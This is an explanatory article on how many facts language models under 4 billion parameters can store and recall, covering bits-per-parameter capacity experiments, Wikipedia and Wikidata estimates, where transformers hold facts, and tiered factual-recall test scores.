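# How much factual knowledge a language model under 4 billion parameters can hold

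## What the question is and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its abilities depend on its parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a "3B" model has about 3 billion. Models of that size run on a laptop or a phone. They now handle tasks that take many steps of reasoning, but they miss many facts that larger models recall. Researchers disagree about whether better training can close that gap or only more parameters can.

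MiniCPM5-2B, which the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB released in September 2026, is a typical case. *MiniCPM5-2B* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives its exact size as 2,516,756,480 parameters, half a billion more than the name suggests. *Introducing LFM3* (Liquid AI, 2026), which compares the company's own new small model with several rivals, reports that MiniCPM5-2B solves about 71% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Solving one requires understanding the task, choosing a method and writing a program that gives the right output on a set of test inputs. On AA-Omniscience, a test of hard factual questions, the same model answers about 9% correctly. Its score is low partly because it often declines to answer, but a somewhat larger rival that attempts nearly every question still reaches only about 16%.

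*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests language models of many sizes on 1,400 questions, including the year Hunan Normal University, a provincial university in southern China, was founded. The answer is 1938. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, gets it wrong, and the larger Qwen 3 32B gets it right. A 3B model is less than half the size of Qwen 2.5 7B, so it will probably fail too, though a particular 3B model might happen to have the year. Thinking longer does not help much, because nothing in the university's name leads to 1938, whereas the statement of a programming problem contains nearly everything needed to solve it.

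### Parameters, tokens and training

A parameter is a number that the model learns during training. *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?*, in Quanta Magazine, calls parameters "adjustable knobs", though training adjusts them, not a person. When the model runs, it converts the text into lists of numbers and combines these with its parameters, layer by layer, to produce a prediction. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, so a 3-billion-parameter model takes up about 6 gigabytes. Quantization reduces the size by storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter, Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B fits into about 1 gigabyte.

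A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, which has about 262,000 entries for Google's Gemma 4 models. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each entry, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It recalls facts in the same way, without looking them up in a separate store. A model "knows" when Hunan Normal University opened if, when asked for the founding year, it gives a high probability to the tokens that spell 1938.

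Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model acquires most of its facts. The parameters start as random numbers. The training program takes a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that comes next, and shifts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A web page that mentions the university's opening in 1938 shifts the parameters slightly towards predicting that year. Each appearance of a fact in the training text is called an exposure.

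A model under 4 billion parameters trains on far more text than it can store. Liquid AI pretrained LFM3-1.7B on 22 trillion tokens, or about 13,000 per parameter. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five small models from Ai2, an American non-profit research institute. The largest, Olmicro 2.7B, trained on 5.27 trillion tokens over all its training stages, or roughly 2,000 per parameter. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes the parameters as a dense encoding of the whole training text. He gives this as the intuitive reason larger models recall more, since they have more room to compress the text into.

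Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training is all the later training meant to change that. Usually the model first trains on examples of good responses, then goes through reinforcement learning, where it produces many answers and training reinforces the ones that scored well. LFM3-1.7B went through four post-training stages, the first of which alone covered 1.75 trillion tokens of chat, reasoning, tool use and similar material. Post-training also affects whether a model attempts a question or replies that it does not know, so a test score depends on more than the knowledge stored during pretraining.

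Closed-book recall means answering a factual question from the model's parameters alone, without a search engine or documents. Most people who use an online assistant never see it on its own, because the assistant may be searching behind the scenes. A model that runs offline on a phone has to rely entirely on closed-book recall. Google DeepMind warns that its Gemma 4 models "are not knowledge bases" and may give incorrect or outdated statements.

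### What counts as a fact

"Knowledge" is too broad to measure all at once, so Li uses a narrower unit, the fact. Li defines a fact as a link between an entity, an attribute and a value that nobody could work out from other facts or from regularities in language. For example, Hunan Normal University is an entity, its founding year is an attribute, and 1938 is the value. The university's age in 2026 is not a separate fact, because 88 follows by subtraction. For the same reason, Li excluded questions about the systematic names of chemical elements, alphabetical order and arithmetic on years, which would test reasoning because a model could answer them by rule.

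The boundary between knowing a fact and guessing it is slightly blurred. Someone who has never heard of a university can still guess that it opened after 1500, and someone asked for a European capital will often be right if they name the country's largest city. Li concedes this and chose questions that such guesses rarely answer correctly, such as those that ask for the exact year rather than just the century.

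The definition also leaves out much that people would call knowledge, including skills such as long division and an understanding of subjects such as photosynthesis. Understanding photosynthesis involves connected statements, several of which follow from the others, so a model may need to store less for it than for an equal number of unrelated dates. Popular tests mix these kinds of knowledge. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers have long quoted as a measure of general ability, combines language, mathematics and general knowledge, and a high score on it does not show which of them the model is good at.

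### Three readings of "broad knowledge"

People who ask whether a 3B model can have broad factual knowledge may have quite different things in mind.

The narrowest reading of "factual knowledge" is what most educated people know, such as capital cities, famous composers, and the first prime minister of India. A wider reading covers anything with a Wikipedia page, which means millions of entities, most of them unfamiliar to any given reader. The widest also includes the long tail, the vast number of facts that appear in text only occasionally, unlike the few that appear constantly. Examples are the founding years of minor colleges, the tributaries of rivers in thinly populated regions, and the research topics of rarely cited scientists.

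Li's questions cover all three. They fall into seven tiers of obscurity, and for each tier Li gives the range of sizes at which a model with ordinary training begins to answer reliably.

| Reading | Example from Li's test | Answer | Model size at which answers become reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What educated people know | Capital of Norway | Oslo | 0.1B to 0.5B |
| What educated people know | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | Edward Elgar | 0.5B to 7B |
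| Has a Wikipedia page | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 1938 | 7B to 32B |
| Has a Wikipedia page | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 1980 | 32B to 235B |
| Long tail | Founding year of Universitas Imelda Medan | 2019 | 1,000B to 10,000B |
| Long tail | Country of the mountain Tadekho Hill | Canada | above 10,000B |

The sorting into readings is rough, and the tiers do not follow human ideas of what is obscure. The year of the Battle of Hastings, which any British schoolchild knows, is in the same tier as Hunan Normal University. The second and third readings also overlap, because plenty of long-tail entities have a Wikipedia page that hardly anyone opens. Li took 557 questions from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and 546 of them were in tiers beyond the reach of Qwen 2.5 7B. This shows that a model of this size can lack facts that are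 on Wikipedia, but it does not estimate how much of Wikipedia such a model misses, because Li picked these questions largely to fill the harder tiers.

So the answer depends on how the question is read. A good 3B model holds most of what educated people know, some of what Wikipedia covers (mainly the better-known part), and very little of the long tail. The largest models also do badly on the long tail. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with between 10 and 50 citations.

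### Small models in late 2026

No agreed parameter count separates small language models from large ones. In March 2025 Quanta Magazine put the upper end of the new small models at around 10 billion parameters. Models below 4 billion have since become a common point of comparison, and from here on "small model" means a model below that size.

Several models under 4 billion parameters are recent. LFM3-1.7B came out in October 2026. On 30 November, Ai2 released the Olmicro models, base models for researchers to study, with 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. MiniCPM5-2B is also out. The French company Mistral offers a slightly larger model, which has a language model of 3.4 billion parameters and a separate part of 0.4 billion for processing images, according to Mistral's *Ministral 3 3B Base 2512*.

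A model's name doesn't reliably indicate its size. Qwen3.5-4B has 4.7 billion parameters, just over the 4 billion limit. Google DeepMind counts 2.3 billion "effective" parameters in Gemma 4 E2B, but 5.1 billion including its embeddings, which are large tables where the model looks up a few numbers for each token. Gemma 4 E2B is therefore under the limit only if those tables are left out.

MiniCPM5-2B is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. OpenBMB also makes a model of this kind, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, reports that it has 15 billion parameters, of which 2.77 billion are active for any one token. It needs about as much computation per token as a 3B dense model, but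 it has five times as many parameters in which to store facts. Li's results suggest that total size is the better guide to recall, so for questions about stored knowledge it belongs with the 15B models. The simplest case to keep in mind is a dense model of about 3 billion parameters.

### The positions

Li argues that a model's size limits how many facts it can store, and that better training does not raise the limit. A fact that can't be inferred from others must take up space in the parameters, which hold only a few bits each. Li compared 100 models with published parameters, released between September 2023 and June 2026, and found no detectable improvement in factual recall over time after accounting for size.

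Others expect small models to catch up because they have improved so quickly. Goedecke compares GPT-3, which probably has 175 billion parameters and scored about 44% on MMLU, with a 3B Gemma model that scored about 65%. According to the "densing law", capability per parameter doubles roughly every three and a half months. Better data partly explains this, as does distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, while the large model can supply its probabilities for every possible token, which gives the small model much more information to learn from.

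If capability per parameter rises for facts as it does for exam scores, some future 3B model will recall the founding year of Hunan Normal University and most of what a 32B model recalls today. If Li is right, a 3B model could learn that year only by using capacity that would otherwise hold something else.

A third view is that the missing year hardly matters, because a small model needs only to reason well and know how to look up facts. Goedecke describes this idea as a "cognitive core", a model of 3 billion parameters or fewer devoted entirely to finding information and thinking about it. Goedecke likes the prospect but doubts that anyone can separate reasoning so cleanly from the facts a model learned it from.

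## How many bits of fact a parameter can store

If every fact has to take up room in the parameters, as Li argues, the number of facts a model can hold depends on how much each parameter can store. Researchers have measured this by training models on invented or random data, whose information content they know exactly. One team found about 2 bits per parameter and another about 3.6. At those rates, a 3B model could hold anywhere from tens of millions of facts to about a billion, depending mostly on how many bits each fact takes.

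### What a fact costs

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding a university's founding year within a 500-year range takes about nine such questions, because each one halves the range and nine halvings cover 512 years. The exact figure is log₂ 500, or 8.97 bits. A date of birth within a 200-year span takes about 16 bits.

These bit counts assume that the model has no information about which values are more likely. If it had learned that China's provincial universities opened between 1900 and 1960, only about 60 years would be possible for Hunan Normal University, and storing its founding year, 1938, would take about 6 bits instead of 9. Any general pattern that helps a model predict a fact reduces the bits needed to store it.

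A model can also store part of a fact. If it gives 1938 a probability of one half, only 1 bit of uncertainty is left, so it has stored 8 of the 9 bits. If it spreads its probability evenly over the ten years of the 1930s, it has stored between 5 and 6 bits but will still answer wrongly nine times out of ten. A count of stored bits is therefore higher than the number of correct answers suggests, which matters when comparing studies that use different measures.

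### Invented biographies and the 2-bit result

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and wrote a short biography of each. Every person was randomly assigned a date of birth, one of 200 birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 fields of study and one of 263 employers. A random pronoun adds one more bit. The biographies also give a city of work, but the employer determines it, so it adds no information. In total, each person's attributes contain 47.6 bits.

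The names also carry information. Allen-Zhu and Li drew them from a pool of 160 million, so a model that has learned which 10 million occur has narrowed the pool by a factor of 16, which adds 4 bits per person. The information about all 10 million people therefore totals about 516 million bits.

To work out how many of those bits a trained model has kept, Allen-Zhu and Li prove a bit complexity lower bound. If there are N facts, each with T equally likely values, there are T to the power N possible datasets. A model that can reproduce whichever one it trained on must have at least that many different settings of its weights, so the weights must contain at least N × log₂ T bits. For models that recall imperfectly, the full theorem subtracts the uncertainty that remains. The theorem only works for random data, because an engineer could build any one fixed dataset into a program with no parameters.

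Dividing the result by the number of parameters gives the capacity ratio. For the biographies it is

$$R = \frac{N\,(\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}) + N\,(\log_2 S_0 - \ell_{\text{value}})}{P}$$

where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible attribute combinations and P the number of parameters. The two ℓ terms are the model's remaining uncertainty, in bits, about a person's name and about that person's attributes. Only those words count. A model earns nothing for predicting "received mentorship and guidance from", which appears in many biographies and says nothing about anyone in particular.

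Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. The models were transformers, like nearly all current language models, and similar to OpenAI's GPT-2. At every data size, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned it almost perfectly. Capacity changed little with the models' depth and width, or with the number of attributes, the length of the values and the number of possible values. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity either.

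Reaching 2 bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures per fact. With 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. A model can be exposed to the same fact many times in one pass over the training data. One pass over the web may include the capital of the United States a million times and the founding year of a minor college twice. In the biographies, each exposure usually had new wording, because the researchers used 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffled the order.

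The new wordings matter because a model can memorize a sentence without being able to answer a question about it. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their models on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models could use nearly everything they had stored to answer. Only those at the limit of their capacity lost accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2.

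A model reaches the peak of 2 bits per parameter only if training goes well. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) repeated the biography test with models of 2.5 million to 50 million parameters, mainly to study weights of very low precision. Even at ordinary 16-bit precision, one of the three runs at 50 million parameters became far worse at predicting names about 70% of the way through training.

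### Random text and the 3.6-bit result

A model can predict real text by recalling it or by working it out. If it correctly continues "2 to the power of 100 is", it may have seen that line before, or it may have learned to multiply. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) rules out the second possibility by training models on data that contain no patterns. Each training example is a string of 64 tokens, and each token is picked at random from a list of 2,048, so it carries 11 bits. One string therefore contains 704 bits, and nothing in one string helps to predict another.

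One study measures memorization as compression. The higher the probability a model assigns to a string, the fewer bits it takes to encode that string, and the number of bits saved counts as what the model has memorized about it. The study trained the same model on larger and larger sets of strings. The total saving rose with the amount of data until it reached a plateau, which the study took as the model's capacity.

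Models with 16-bit weights stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter across 16 combinations of depth and width, and the paper's main estimate is about 3.6. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 random strings.

The 3.6-bit capacity figure comes from models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, so applying it to a 3B model means extrapolating at least 150-fold. The abstract describes hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model was used to test a formula for predicting whether someone can tell from a model's output that a given passage was in its training data. The biography experiments went up to 0.5 billion parameters, so the 2-bit figure needs only a sixfold extrapolation.

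Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text. The models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text, they memorized less of each passage and became better at predicting unseen text. One explanation they offer is that a full model has to share information between examples, which pushes it towards general patterns. Current small models train on thousands of tokens per parameter, far more than enough to fill their capacity.

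### Why the figures differ

The main difference is what each team counts. In the random strings, every token is information, and every bit the model can predict counts. In the biographies, only the names and attributes count, although the model also has to learn the English around them, which seems to use some capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single fixed biography, capacity fell slightly, which they attributed to the model memorizing sentence structures.

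The models also have to retrieve what they store in different ways. A model only has to continue a random string from its beginning, but it has to recall a person's birth city or employer in any order and in response to many wordings, which probably takes extra capacity.

Morris and colleagues also repeated their data far more often. They trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, so each string in a set of 36,000, about the most their 6.86-million-parameter model could hold, appeared roughly 57,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated each biography 1,000 times. They doubt that longer training would have raised their figure much, but they did not publish runs on that scale.

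Neither team ran the other's test, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributes. The setup clearly matters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' random-data approach to its own family of small transformers and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Capacity again grew linearly with size, but at less than a quarter of the rate Morris and colleagues found. Li treats the published results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. For factual questions the 2-bit figure is the better guide, because it counts facts that a model can give when asked.

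### What a 3B model could hold

At 2 bits per parameter, 3 billion parameters hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. At 3.6 bits, they hold 10.8 billion bits, or 1.35 gigabytes. These capacities are between an eighth and a little under a quarter of the 6 gigabytes that the 16-bit weights take up. Much of the weights' precision does not end up as stored information, but it helps training make the fine adjustments it needs.

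The number of bits needed to store a fact depends on what the model already knows. Nine bits are enough for a university's founding year if the model already stores the university for other reasons. If the model has no other facts about an obscure university, it also has to learn that the name exists. Picking out one name from 160 million takes about 27 bits, which brings the total to 36. If the value is also a name, as with the author of a little-known book, the total passes 50. The table gives the number of facts that would fill a 3B model at each number of bits per fact. The 1-bit column is the biography result for facts with only 100 exposures.

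| Cost per fact | What costs about that much | At 1 bit per parameter | At 2 bits | At 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 bits | A year within a 500-year range | 333 million | 667 million | 1.2 billion |
| 27 bits | A full name from a pool of 160 million | 111 million | 222 million | 400 million |
| 50 bits | All the attributes of one invented person | 60 million | 120 million | 216 million |
| 100 bits | Nine words, each from 2,048 equally likely ones | 30 million | 60 million | 108 million |

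Going from 9 to 100 bits per fact cuts the estimated number of facts by a factor of 11, while the difference between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter changes it by less than a factor of 2. The middle estimate, 120 million facts at 50 bits each, is a reasonable one to remember for a fully trained model, though it could easily be several times too high or too low.

However good the training, weights that occupy 48 billion bits can hold at most 48 billion bits of information, or 960 million facts at 50 bits each. Better methods might close some of the gap between 120 million facts and this limit, which depends only on the model's size and precision.

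Filling a 3B model at 2 bits per parameter would take biographies of about 125 million invented people. At roughly 70 tokens per biography, the thousand exposures needed for each would total nearly 9 trillion tokens. That is more than Olmicro 2.7B trained on but less than half of what LFM3-1.7B did, so the amount of text is feasible. But web text doesn't repeat facts evenly. A few appear millions of times and most hardly at all. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing in low-quality text lowers capacity much further.

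A working model has to learn things besides facts. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained a 30-million-parameter model on 200,000 facts together with an equal number of examples of another task, such as judging whether a product review is positive. The model memorized fewer facts than when trained on facts alone, and did slightly worse at the other task. The numbers in the table assume a model that only stores facts, so they are upper estimates for a working model.

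### Wikipedia in 7 billion parameters, Wikidata in a trillion

From their figure of 2 bits per parameter, Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a well-trained 7B model could hold 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. At about the same time, Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorize Wikidata. The two claims seem incompatible, since Wikidata contains much of the same information as Wikipedia.

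Lu and colleagues used real facts, mainly from a table of 10 million Chinese companies with 22 fields each, including founding date, legal representative and office longitude. They turned each entry into a question and trained models on it repeatedly, once per pass. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts for which it got more than 95% of the answers exactly right. Like the other teams, they found that capacity grows linearly with model size. A line fitted to their smaller models correctly predicted the capacity of their largest, which had 0.5 billion parameters in total and 308 million outside its embedding table. They then repeated the test on Wikidata facts with 100 passes and extended the line to all of Wikidata's roughly 15 billion facts.

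That is about 67 parameters per fact, so a model with 3 billion parameters outside its embedding table would hold about 45 million facts. The table above gives 60 million for the same number of exposures and 50 bits per fact. The two estimates are fairly close, although they come from quite different experiments.

The apparent conflict comes mostly from the size of the collections. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7B model can store 14 billion bits, which is less than 1 bit for each of Wikidata's 15 billion facts, so the 2-bit result also implies that the model cannot hold Wikidata. At 50 bits per fact, Wikidata contains 750 billion bits. Storing them would take 375 billion parameters at 2 bits each, or 750 billion at 1 bit each, the capacity with 100 exposures. Lu and colleagues' estimate of 1,000 billion is only a third higher than 750 billion.

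Several other assumptions widen the gap. Lu and colleagues assume 100 training passes, but in their own tests capacity kept rising until about 1,000, so longer training would shrink their estimate. They require exact answers, while the capacity ratio also counts partly known facts. They also extrapolate more than 3,000-fold, from 308 million parameters to a trillion, compared with 14-fold for the 7B claim.

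The weakest part of the 7B claim is the amount of knowledge in Wikipedia and textbooks, which Allen-Zhu and Li did not measure. They count 4.5 billion words in English Wikipedia and estimate at most 16 billion in textbooks, assuming 100,000 books of 160,000 words. They believe these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits, or about 0.7 bits per word. Their own sample biography contains 47.6 bits in 54 words, or about 0.9 bits per word. At that density, the whole collection would contain 18 billion bits, too many for a 7B model. English Wikipedia alone would contain 4 billion, which a 3B model could hold with some room to spare.

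The estimate of 0.9 bits per word may not be right for Wikipedia. An article that repeats what other articles say adds little information, and much of its prose is padding between facts, while a list of minor planets or football results may add far more. The estimate also depends on whether a model can save space when facts overlap, and the evidence is mixed. Lu and colleagues found that learning both who represents a company and which company that person runs uses as much of a model's capacity as learning two unrelated facts. The same was true of facts that could be worked out with a little arithmetic, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes. Closely linked fields of one company, such as its type and the code for that type, did share space. If real models store overlapping facts separately, as these results suggest, Wikipedia will take up more room than its information content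 implies.

A 3B model could hold a large part of what Wikipedia says only if it saw each fact about a thousand times and had almost nothing else to learn, and no current model meets those conditions. It could not hold Wikidata under any conditions, because even at the hard ceiling of 48 billion bits it would have only about 3 bits for each Wikidata fact.

### Whether capacity grows in proportion to size

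All these estimates assume that a model with twice the parameters can hold twice the facts. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They argue that earlier teams trained too briefly and tuned their training settings too little, and that both problems hurt large models more than small ones.

Their test uses random triples of subject, relation and object, with one token for each part. For each dataset size, they searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn every fact, where width is the length of the lists of numbers a model passes between its layers. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact and ran a long automated search for the best training settings. Over 11 datasets from 45 to 49,920 facts, the width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Statistical tests rejected every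 other form they tried, including straight lines and power laws. At a fixed width, extra layers helped less and less.

Taken at face value, this would overturn the calculation for a 3B model. If the width a model needs grows so slowly, the attention and feed-forward layers that make up most of a transformer could store far more facts with little increase in size.

But the result leaves out the embedding table, which grows with the dataset because every entity in these experiments has its own token. The counting argument applies to all of a model's weights together, and random facts cannot fit into fewer bits than they contain. If the slow-growing layers hold too few bits, the embedding table must hold the rest. Suppose the number of entities grows in proportion to the number of facts N. The table's size then grows as N times the width, or N × log N. The information in the facts grows at the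 same rate, because each fact links to one object from a list that also gets longer. On that reading, the result is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter across the whole model.

A language model on a phone cannot use this trick to the same extent, because its vocabulary is fixed and Hunan Normal University has no row in the embedding table. The model has to recognize the name from several tokens that also occur in thousands of other names, and the layers above the table have to supply the year. Basareh and colleagues give good reason to think that published figures understate what longer and better-tuned training could achieve. Their models also saved space on some overlapping facts, such as relations that hold in both directions, where Lu and colleagues' models saved nothing. Neither finding shows that a 3B model can exceed the 48-billion-bit ceiling, and their largest dataset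 contains less than 1/2,000 of the 120 million facts at issue.

### Where the facts sit

A transformer is a stack of layers, each usually with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that when the model processes "founded in", it can use information from "Hunan Normal University" a few tokens earlier. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. In GPT-2's design, the feed-forward part has about two-thirds of a layer's parameters.

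*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposes that the feed-forward part works like a memory that the model consults by pattern. In a simplified form, with its constant terms left out, the calculation is

$$\text{output} = \phi(x\,W_K)\,W_V$$

where x is the list of numbers at the current position. The model compares x with each of the keys, which are stored in the matrix W_K. Every key responds to some pattern in the text, and the function φ turns the strength of each match into a weight. The model then adds up the corresponding values from W_V, each multiplied by its weight. A value makes certain next tokens more likely. In the simplest picture, one key would respond to Hunan Normal University together with a request for a founding year, and its value would push the prediction towards 1938.

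In a real model, facts must share keys and combine them. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a layer typically has four times as many keys as x has numbers. A 3B model with GPT-2's proportions and 2,048 numbers in x would have about 60 layers and half a million keys. If it holds 120 million facts, there are about 240 facts for every key.

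*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) gives direct evidence that a feed-forward layer (MLP) can hold facts as a replaceable unit. Small transformers learned sentences about books and their authors, storing the facts in one such layer. The researchers then replaced that layer with one that held a different set of authors. This changed the facts but largely preserved the grammar, as error on ordinary words such as "the" and "of" rose by only about 3%. These models were purpose-built, though, and a model trained on web text does not separate facts from grammar so cleanly.

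Attention layers store facts too. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward layers from their models, the remaining parameters still stored about 2 bits each after 1,000 exposures. With 100 exposures, capacity fell by a factor of more than 1.5, so the feed-forward layers seem to make facts quicker to learn. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reports that the same number of parameters stored two to eight times as many facts when the test only required a model to recall its training facts, without checking that the feed-forward layer was responsible. The adjacent attention layer had probably stored some of them.

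Allen-Zhu and Li also removed the last layer of models that were close to full. The models often lost much more knowledge than that layer's proportional share, which would be about a twentieth in a 20-layer model. They compare this way of storing knowledge to a safe with several combination locks, because recalling a single fact depends on many layers at once.

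## How much small models recall in tests

Capacity estimates give the number of facts a model could hold if it stored nothing else, so researchers have to question a working model to find out how many it recalls. The most useful test for small models is Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP), because Li asked the same questions of models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A typical 3B model scores about 32%, answering nearly all the easiest questions correctly, about a third of the moderately obscure ones, and almost none of the rest.

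### How Li built the test

GPT-5, an OpenAI model, wrote 401 of the 1,400 questions. Li prompted it for several levels of obscurity, but about 82% of its questions were easy, even when the prompt asked for hard ones. A model can only write questions about facts it already has, so Li took the harder ones from databases. For the 557 Wikidata questions, Li sampled entities by Wikipedia page views to vary their obscurity. Another 345 questions are about computer scientists, whom Li sampled by citation count from two catalogues of academic publications. Li wrote the remaining 97 by hand or carried them over from earlier versions of the test.

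For each computer scientist, the model must name the person's main subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Without the second part, a model with no knowledge of the researcher could score by guessing a popular subfield such as computer architecture. A reply with only the right subfield earns half a point.

Li sorted the questions into tiers using six reference models of increasing size. The smallest model that answers a question correctly sets its tier, and questions that none of the six can answer go into tier 7. If a smaller model got a question right and a larger one got it wrong, Li took this as a sign that the question was ambiguous and dropped it, which removed about 15% of the candidates.

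| Tier | Smallest reference model that answers correctly | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Designer of the Sydney Opera House | Jørn Utzon |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Most common isotope of hydrogen | Protium |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Year of the Camp David Accords | 1978 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | First year of the journal *Cancer* | 1948 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1,000B) | Founding year of the State Polytechnic of Indramayu | 2014 |
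| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 2006 |
| 7 | None | Where the river Bolshaya Khopa ends | The Soyana |

Each model answers every question once, always choosing the most probable next token. Google's Gemini 3 Flash model then classes each reply as correct, wrong or a refusal. A correct answer earns one point, and any other reply earns none. Each tier's score is the average over its questions, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the seven tier scores.

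The overall score therefore depends on how many hard tiers Li included, and doesn't measure the share of all facts that a model knows. Adding two more hard tiers would lower every model's score. A model that got every question right in tiers 1 and 2 and none in the others would score 2/7, or 29%, close to what a 3B model gets.

### How the score rises with size

Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, so its size is public. The line is

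$$A = 0.159\,\log_{10} N + 0.242$$

where A is the overall score as a fraction and N is the number of parameters in billions. For a 3B model, log₁₀ 3 is 0.477, and 0.159 × 0.477 + 0.242 gives 0.318, or about 32%. A 30B model comes out at 48% and a 1,000B model at 72%. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores between models (R² = 0.910).

Because the formula uses the logarithm of model size, each doubling of parameters adds about 5 points, whether the model grows from 3B to 6B or from 500B to 1,000B. A tenfold increase, such as from 3B to 30B, adds about 16 points.

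Individual models deviate from the line. Li puts the 90% range at a factor of 3.2 in size either way, or about 8 points of score, so a 3B model could reasonably score anywhere from 24% to 40%. Scores vary widely below 4 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B scores like a model a quarter of its size, while Mistral's Ministral 3B scores like one with 6 billion parameters.

Part of the straight line comes from the way Li built the test. Li lists sizes for the first five reference models, and each is roughly 4 to 15 times larger than the one before. A model that passes one of them should gain about one more tier, which is a seventh of the total score. From Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Kimi K2.5, that makes four tiers, or 57 points, over a roughly 2,000-fold increase in size. That is about 17 points per factor of ten, close to the slope of 16 that Li measured, and reference models with different spacing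 would have given a different slope.

Most models from other companies also fall near the line, though the design does not force them to. Li left out each of the 93 models in turn, refitted the line to the others and used it to predict the missing model's size from its score. The prediction was within a factor of two of the actual size for 72% of the models. Other factual tests show a similar pattern without a ladder. Developers have reported scores for ten open-weight models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI researchers published in 2024, and these scores also rise closely with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.904).

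### Scores tier by tier

The average does not show where the gains come from. The table gives Li's scores, in percent, for six models of between about 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, with a 31B model and one of OpenAI's large models for comparison. Meta makes the Llama models and Hugging Face makes SmolLM2.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
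| Gemma 3 1B | 81 | 48 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87 | 60 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 95 | 80 | 17 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95 | 88 | 31 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 31.8 |
| Ministral 3B | 96 | 89 | 40 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98 | 79 | 26 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 33.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99 | 99 | 68 | 34 | 13 | 9 | 8 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 67 | 20 | 82.6 |

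Llama 3.2 3B scores 88% on tier 2, 31% on tier 3 and 7% on tier 4, while Llama 3.2 1B scores only 60% on tier 2. Gemma 4 31B's score drops between tiers 3 and 5, and GPT-5.5's drops only after tier 5. Larger models recall the same easy facts as small ones, plus more obscure ones. Across all 93 models, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 7 points on tier 1, 28 on tier 3 and 30 on tier 4.

The tiers are less sharply separated than the ladder suggests. A question belongs in tier 3 only if Qwen 2.5 7B got it wrong, so that model should score zero there. It scores 31%, the same as Llama 3.2 3B, which is less than half its size. Half points on questions about researchers can explain only a little of this, because those questions make up about a sixth of the tier.

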